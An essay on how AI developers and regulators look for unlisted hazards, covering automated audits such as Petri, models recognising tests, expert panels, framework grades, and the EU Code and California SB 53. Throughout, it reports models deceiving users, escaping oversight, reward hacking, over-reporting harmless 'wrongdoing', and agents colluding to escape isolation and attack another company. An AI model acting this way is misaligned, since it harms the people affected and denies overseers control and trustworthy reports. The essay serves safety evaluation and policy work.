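Once researchers suspect a hazard, they can measure how often signs of it appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for signs that AI was undermining people's control over their beliefs and decisions. About one conversation in 300 showed markers of severe vulnerability in the user, and about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried minimal risk, so an average over all conversations would understate the problem in the more personal ones.

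Eight days of conversations can't reveal harms that develop in one person over several months. The company also has to be able to see the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues left out business customers, including developers who connect their own software to Claude. A tool for studying customers' conversations would not have detected the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were still in testing.

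### Automated audits

Researchers can look for dangerous behaviour before release by putting a model in invented situations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool that uses other AI models to automate most of this testing. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario, such as a hospital patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. An auditor model then plays the patient, or whoever else the scenario needs, and makes up the results of any software used by the model being tested, called the target. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user, and researchers read the most interesting transcripts.

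In its first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as auditor and as judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each model tested. Some of the tested models were deceptive, tried to escape oversight or cooperated with misuse. Some also tried to report wrongdoing by their fictional employers, sometimes when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

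The auditors and judges also made mistakes. As the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one badly formed tool call in about 30%. As a judge, GPT-5 seemed to favour OpenAI's models. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85. These errors matter more for ranking models than for finding hazards, since a researcher can check a worrying transcript by reading it.

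Audits can create situations that seldom occur in real use, but rare failures are still hard to catch. Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of 10,000 situations of a certain kind. A random sample of 555 such situations would include a failure only about 5% of the time, but a service that met them a million times a day would have about 100 failures daily. An auditor improves on these odds by steering the conversation towards situations where the model is more likely to fail. Auditing is less useful for slow harms, because a simulated conversation ends long before anyone could become dependent on the model.

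The main limit on finding unlisted hazards is that people still have to supply the ideas. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on one. The "misaligned behavior" scale is more open-ended than the rest of the scoring and is meant to catch anything concerning. Judges sometimes gave high scores on it against their instructions because a transcript contained something else worth noticing. Anthropic added scales such as "disappointing behavior" so that judges could record these observations there instead. Transcripts flagged in this way are a good place to start looking for unlisted hazards.

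Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, including some about collusion between agents, six months before OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face. Testing with scenarios like these might have shown OpenAI that its agents would cooperate. It probably would not have exposed the flaws in how OpenAI isolated them, because the auditor invents the target's environment and can't reproduce a flaw that nobody knows about.

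### Making audits harder to recognize

Models often detect that a Petri scenario is a test. Some clues are obvious, such as messages dated earlier than the model's own training data. Others are stylistic. In Petri's first version, auditors playing human users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real users did.

For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many of the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. However, Anthropic worked mainly from cases where a model stated its suspicion, so a model that noticed the test without saying so could go uncounted. The changes also made some opportunities to misbehave so subtle that models missed them, which can make a model look better behaved than it is.

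Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual products. In audits for reward hacking, where a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, the average share of transcripts that passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This suggests the less realistic tests hadn't missed much reward hacking, which is mildly reassuring, though the result might be different for deception.

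*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used 50 scenarios drawn at random from the 181 in Petri 2.0, after removing 32 that didn't suit the experiment. The researchers had a model criticize and rewrite the auditor's messages, and in a separate set of coding scenarios they ran the target inside realistic coding software. Combining the two methods tripled the share of transcripts that passed for real. Anthropic's third version of Petri offers an add-on called Dish that uses a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that developers and outsiders can trust the results more.

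A newer approach starts audits from real interactions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes the opening of a real, harmless coding session and continues it as an audit. Anthropic did something similar with its staff's coding sessions when it tested Claude Mythos 5. These audits are harder for a model to recognize as tests, but they can start only from situations that people have already recorded, which is a drawback when the aim is to find new hazards.

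It is also hard to know how often a behaviour found in an audit would occur in real use. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an auditor's success can depend on the background material it receives, so a difference between two models may partly reflect how researchers briefed the auditor. Anthropic has written that how much a worrying transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in practice and whether the model would act the same way there.

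### Asking experts

Experts can consider harms that leave no trace in a company's data and that no test has produced. Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews techniques from other safety-critical industries and recommends scenario analysis, in which people describe a possible future and look for what could go wrong in it. OpenAI might have started from the fact that it was running many agents at once and asked how one could affect another. The paper also recommends the fishbone method, which works backwards from a harm by repeatedly asking how it might occur. For OpenAI, that harm could have been an attack on another company.

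Koessler and Schuett recommend the Delphi technique more strongly. A coordinator sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and often anonymously. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The coordinator then circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over several rounds.

Panels mostly make forecasts, so they are better at turning a suspected hazard into a threshold than at discovering new hazards. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points, say from 5% to 15%. The developer could then test models on those tasks, and a pass would correspond to an estimated rise in real-world risk.

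A method that ecologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of the share of unlisted hazards that a panel misses. An exact figure would require the complete list. Suppose two teams work separately, one naming 20 hazards and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it found half of all hazards, there are about 30. Together the teams have named 25, which leaves about five to find.

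This method works only if the teams think independently. If they had read the same papers and shared 13 hazards instead of 10, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 13, or about 23. They would have named 22 and would conclude that they had nearly finished, even though the extra overlap came from their shared reading. OpenAI's 2023 contest suggests this is a real danger, since most entrants stressed a hazard already on the company's list. Developers should therefore recruit people from different fields and collect their ideas before showing them anyone else's.

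### What developers have promised to do

SaferAI graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A score of 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice, 10% that it barely acknowledges the practice, 50% that it describes the practice moderately well, and 100% that it meets the highest standard. The table gives the scores for open-ended red-teaming and for a process to identify new risks after release.

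| Developer | Open-ended red-teaming | Finding new risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 10% |
| Meta, Cohere | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic, Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

Amazon and G42 earned their points for indicating that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA for saying it might test for "emerging risks". The scores for work after release are higher, but Meta set no schedule for its workshops on new threats, and Cohere's process mostly covered security flaws. OpenAI would presumably have scored better with its 2023 framework, which had a workstream for "unknown unknowns".

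Anthropic got zeros, despite having built Clio and Petri, because SaferAI graded only what companies promised in their frameworks, and Anthropic promised neither kind of search in version 2.2 of its policy. A company can search well without promising to, but it can also stop without telling anyone. SaferAI considered Anthropic's open-ended red-teaming from 2022 but couldn't tell whether the company still did it.

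There are reasons to be cautious about these grades. SaferAI took its criteria from its own proposal and had helped G42 write its framework. SaferAI says several of its researchers checked the scoring, but it doesn't mention any review by the companies. Still, it is easy to verify whether a framework mentions a search for unknown risks, so these scores leave less room for bias than most. SaferAI gave the subject little weight. Open-ended red-teaming counts for a fifth of one of four equal parts, so a company could ignore it and still score 95% overall.

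### From a first signal to a threshold

Suppose a developer with 100 million conversations a day finds the pattern reported in *Who's in Charge?*, and 76,000 of those conversations could severely distort someone's view of reality. The response could stall at once if the analysts had no one to report the finding to, or if everyone assumed that another team was dealing with it. A register with a named owner would help prevent this.

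The owner then has to estimate the harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of these conversations leads to a dangerous act, and one in 100 of those acts ends in death or grave injury. That would be 0.76 cases a day, or about 280 a year. Nobody knows the true proportions, so a panel of experts might reasonably give a range of 28 to 2,800 a year, from a tenth of this figure to ten times it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of such cases. The estimate could therefore support either decision, and a developer may have to wait years for a narrower range.

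If the developer goes ahead, it needs a test. Petri already scores models on whether they encourage a user's delusions, but someone would have to work out which score corresponds to an unacceptable number of injuries. The results would also be unreliable if models recognized that they were being tested.

Finally, the company's leaders have to add the threshold to the framework. They could decline because the harm is gradual and falls on one person at a time, or they could put the harm on a watch list instead. Even an approved threshold would have no effect until the developer had built the safeguards.

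Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long this takes.

| Hazard | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escaping isolation at OpenAI | Staff see an agent online, late May 2026 | Wider monitoring rule announced, August 2026 | About 12 weeks |
| Emotional reliance at OpenAI | Study of heavy users, March 2025 | Added to standard tests, October 2025 | About 7 months |
| Automated research at Anthropic | First policy sets no threshold, September 2023 | Threshold, October 2024 | 13 months |
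| Manipulation at Google DeepMind | OpenAI lists persuasion, December 2023 | Exploratory threshold, September 2025 | 21 months |
| Cyberattack at Anthropic | Watch list, October 2024 | No threshold by mid-November 2026 | More than 25 months |

These starting points are not equivalent, and five cases are too few for a reliable average. But they suggest that a developer can change its internal rules within about three months and usually needs one to two years to set a threshold, if it sets one at all. OpenAI took twelve weeks, but for about eight of them nobody connected the May sighting with a wider danger. It made the new rule four weeks after staff traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's own agents.

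Models reach users much faster than that. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got broad access to an early version. So a hazard that first appears in a finished model will almost always have no threshold yet. Until it has one, the developer has to rely on a provisional restriction like the one Anthropic chose.

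## Legal duties to look for unlisted risks and update the framework

A developer that searches for unlisted hazards voluntarily can stop at any time. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both give safety frameworks a basis in law, but they treat unlisted hazards differently. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term broad enough to include harms that nobody has listed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but this requirement covers only a short list of risks named in the law.

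### How the EU Code looks for risks

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that details one way to meet them. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act another way.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack and OpenAI has none for manipulation, so the Code's fixed list already covers more than either company's framework.

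Signatories must also look for other risks. They start by compiling a list of harms that the model might cause to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An appendix gives examples to draw on, including harm to public mental health, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. The developer has to take account of three kinds of information:

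- research that isn't about one particular model, such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, and surveys of how models affect vulnerable people
- what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses
- information from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models) and the Act's scientific panel

The developer then decides which of these harms are systemic, using criteria included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Six other characteristics count towards a risk being systemic, such as growing with the number of users, moving faster than safeguards can, or being hard to reverse. The developer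 also considers where a risk might come from. The Code's list of possible sources includes models "colluding" with one another, which OpenAI's agents did a year later.

For every risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. Some tests must be open-ended and look for unexpected behaviour. The developer also defines risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds and must be measurable. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four named ones, the developer can use other criteria. OpenAI won't track a hazard it can't measure, whereas a signatory that has identified such a hazard must still decide whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error.

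### What happens after release

Signatories must keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. Suggested methods in the Code include collecting users' feedback, watching social media and talking to affected groups. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed. These evaluators may find risks that the developer did not think to look for.

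When a model may have contributed to a serious incident, the developer has to report it to the AI Office. The deadline runs from when the developer learns of the model's involvement:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

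The developer must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines apply whether or not the developer had listed the risk, so the regulator can learn of an unlisted hazard through an incident report.

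Signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. A near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved another company's similar model. The reassessment covers whether the framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. If the company changes the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The company must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

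### California's closed list

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists three things the model could be doing:

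- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be foreseeable, which makes the law a poor tool against a hazard that nobody has imagined.

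The list is narrow even for the hazards it includes. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people intervened at a few decision points. If a similar attack caused $2 billion in damage, a company could argue that the law did not cover the attack because people had intervened.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic's amendment rules don't require a justification, though they are stricter on timing.

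Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include catastrophic harm and loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

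SB 53 explicitly covers internal deployment. A developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. The Hugging Face incident shows why these requirements matter. However, the summaries are confidential and need not include hazards outside the list.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore be penalized for breaking a promise in its framework but not for making a weak one, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover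 or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach to revising frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits. A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Audits would make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but an auditor who checks only compliance with the framework would have no reason to look for hazards missing from it.

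### Emotional reliance under both laws

Suppose a developer is about to release an update that makes some users emotionally reliant on its chatbot, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did.

The EU Code would require the developer to consider the hazard, because public mental health is one of the examples the developer must draw on. The risk would also have several characteristics of a systemic risk. It grows with the number of users, can spread through every product built on the model, and has an irreversible worst outcome.

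The hazard might still fail the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, because much weaker models can also flatter people. But better memory and more convincing conversation probably make people more likely to become attached to a chatbot. A developer could reasonably decide either way, so one that wanted to avoid the extra work could defend leaving the hazard out.

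The named risk of harmful manipulation probably wouldn't cover the update either. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and flattery doesn't fit that definition well.

If the developer did list emotional reliance, it would have to test for it and decide what level of risk was acceptable before release. The Code covers changes in a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, as well as its capabilities. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially affects its behaviour has to finish a new assessment before releasing the change. This is an advantage over OpenAI's framework, which depends on capabilities. But OpenAI didn't realize how much more sycophantic the update was, so it might have concluded that no new assessment was necessary.

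The Code's incident rules could also bring the problem to light. A developer that suspected its chatbot had contributed to a user's suicide would have ten days to report the death, and would have to take the incident into account the next time it looked for systemic risks. A developer that denies any causal link, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, might argue that it had nothing to report. Even so, the AI Office could learn of the death from the press or a complaint and ask why the developer hadn't reported it.

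SB 53 would cover almost none of this hazard, because emotional reliance is not among the three kinds of conduct and the harm happens to one person at a time. If 300 people died after 300 separate conversations, no single incident would come close to the threshold of 50. SB 53 would not require the developer to assess the risk or report the deaths. If the developer promised in its framework to limit emotional reliance, the state might not be able to enforce the promise, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

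California lawmakers wrote SB 53 to address catastrophes, and states can deal with other harms under other laws, as the suits against OpenAI show. But people usually sue after someone has been hurt, whereas the Code at least requires a developer to consider the hazard before release.

### Training compute as a trigger

Both laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models they regulate. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its framework requirement applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would reach the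 EU threshold in about six days and California's in about 58 days.

Training compute can trigger legal duties without reference to a specific hazard, and developers can calculate it before training starts. The trigger's effect depends on the duties attached to it. A model that exceeds California's threshold only has to be assessed for the three listed kinds of conduct, while one that exceeds the EU's is subject to a wider search for risks.

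Compute is a poor measure of risk, however, partly because algorithms improve. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 4.6 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both thresholds.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The Code's chairs wrote in an accompanying statement that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's higher threshold and revenue test covered roughly five to eight companies.

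Some hazards have little to do with training compute. The harm from emotional reliance depends heavily on how many people use a chatbot and how it behaves toward them, and a small change in training can affect that behavior. A company can also make a finished model more useful to attackers by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer. The chairs recommended exploring thresholds based on capability, and OpenAI has proposed using perplexity as part of such a threshold, though perplexity also has gaps.

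California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It does not require a similar review of the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the hazards the law covers.

### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopted it widely.

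The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

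The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and summaries of training data. A separate set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received this second set, though they include developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of hazards that a company has left out of its reports.

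On September 11, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents and received their replies on November 24 (KultureGeek, 2026, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not yet imposed a penalty.

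These cases may settle whether the AI Act covers hazards that arise during testing. The Act has exemptions for research, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the Act requires developers to assess the risks of developing their advanced models, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to do so. On July 20, OpenAI's staff connected their own alert to the break-in. If the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applied, the company would have had until July 25 to report it.

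SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report anything, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The state could argue that agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Commission has shown that it will use its powers to ask questions, but it has not published a decision on whether any company searched properly for unlisted risks, and most of the evidence is in confidential reports. Evidence from California is also scarce, since the state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find violations.

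### Open duties and closed lists

The best argument for a closed list is that its requirements are clear. A developer can check its model against SB 53's three kinds of conduct and two numbers, and a court can decide whether the developer was right. Fining a company for failing to imagine a risk is harder to justify. Many of the Code's requirements depend on the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. Two careful companies could follow that standard and produce different lists, and a small regulator would struggle to show that either was wrong.

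A closed list becomes outdated, though, and only lawmakers can change it. They can do so quickly. After the scandal over Grok's sexualized images in early 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as part of a law that also postponed its rules for high-risk AI. That law entered into force on July 27, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

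The ban was in force less than eleven months after the scandal, which is quicker than most of the developers' own thresholds. But the harm was visible and easy to describe, almost nobody defended it, and lawmakers were already amending the AI Act. Emotional reliance is less visible, harder to describe, and more often defended. Even this ban's scope was not entirely clear when it began to apply, since the Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidelines.

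An open duty is easier to enforce if the regulator judges how a company searched for risks instead of what it found. The AI Office can ask which experts the company consulted, which incidents it reviewed and why it decided that a harm wasn't systemic, without having to prove that the company should have predicted a particular disaster. Companies may treat this as paperwork, so the regulator needs its own view of what they might be missing. The Code's chairs worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching for new developments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the office was at least presenting a review of capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to an advisory body.

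The Code sensibly combines the two approaches by requiring every signatory to include four listed risks and search for others. Its weakest point is where a developer decides that a harm is not systemic. Signatories must describe their search to the AI Office, but the Code does not expressly require them to list the harms they rejected, and the public sees at most a summary. If companies had to publish those harms and explain why they rejected them, outside experts could challenge a decision to leave out emotional reliance before anyone was hurt. California could make a smaller change by adding the definition of catastrophic risk to the Department of Technology's yearly review. The department would then have to tell lawmakers each year whether the list of risks was out of date, though lawmakers would still have to amend it.
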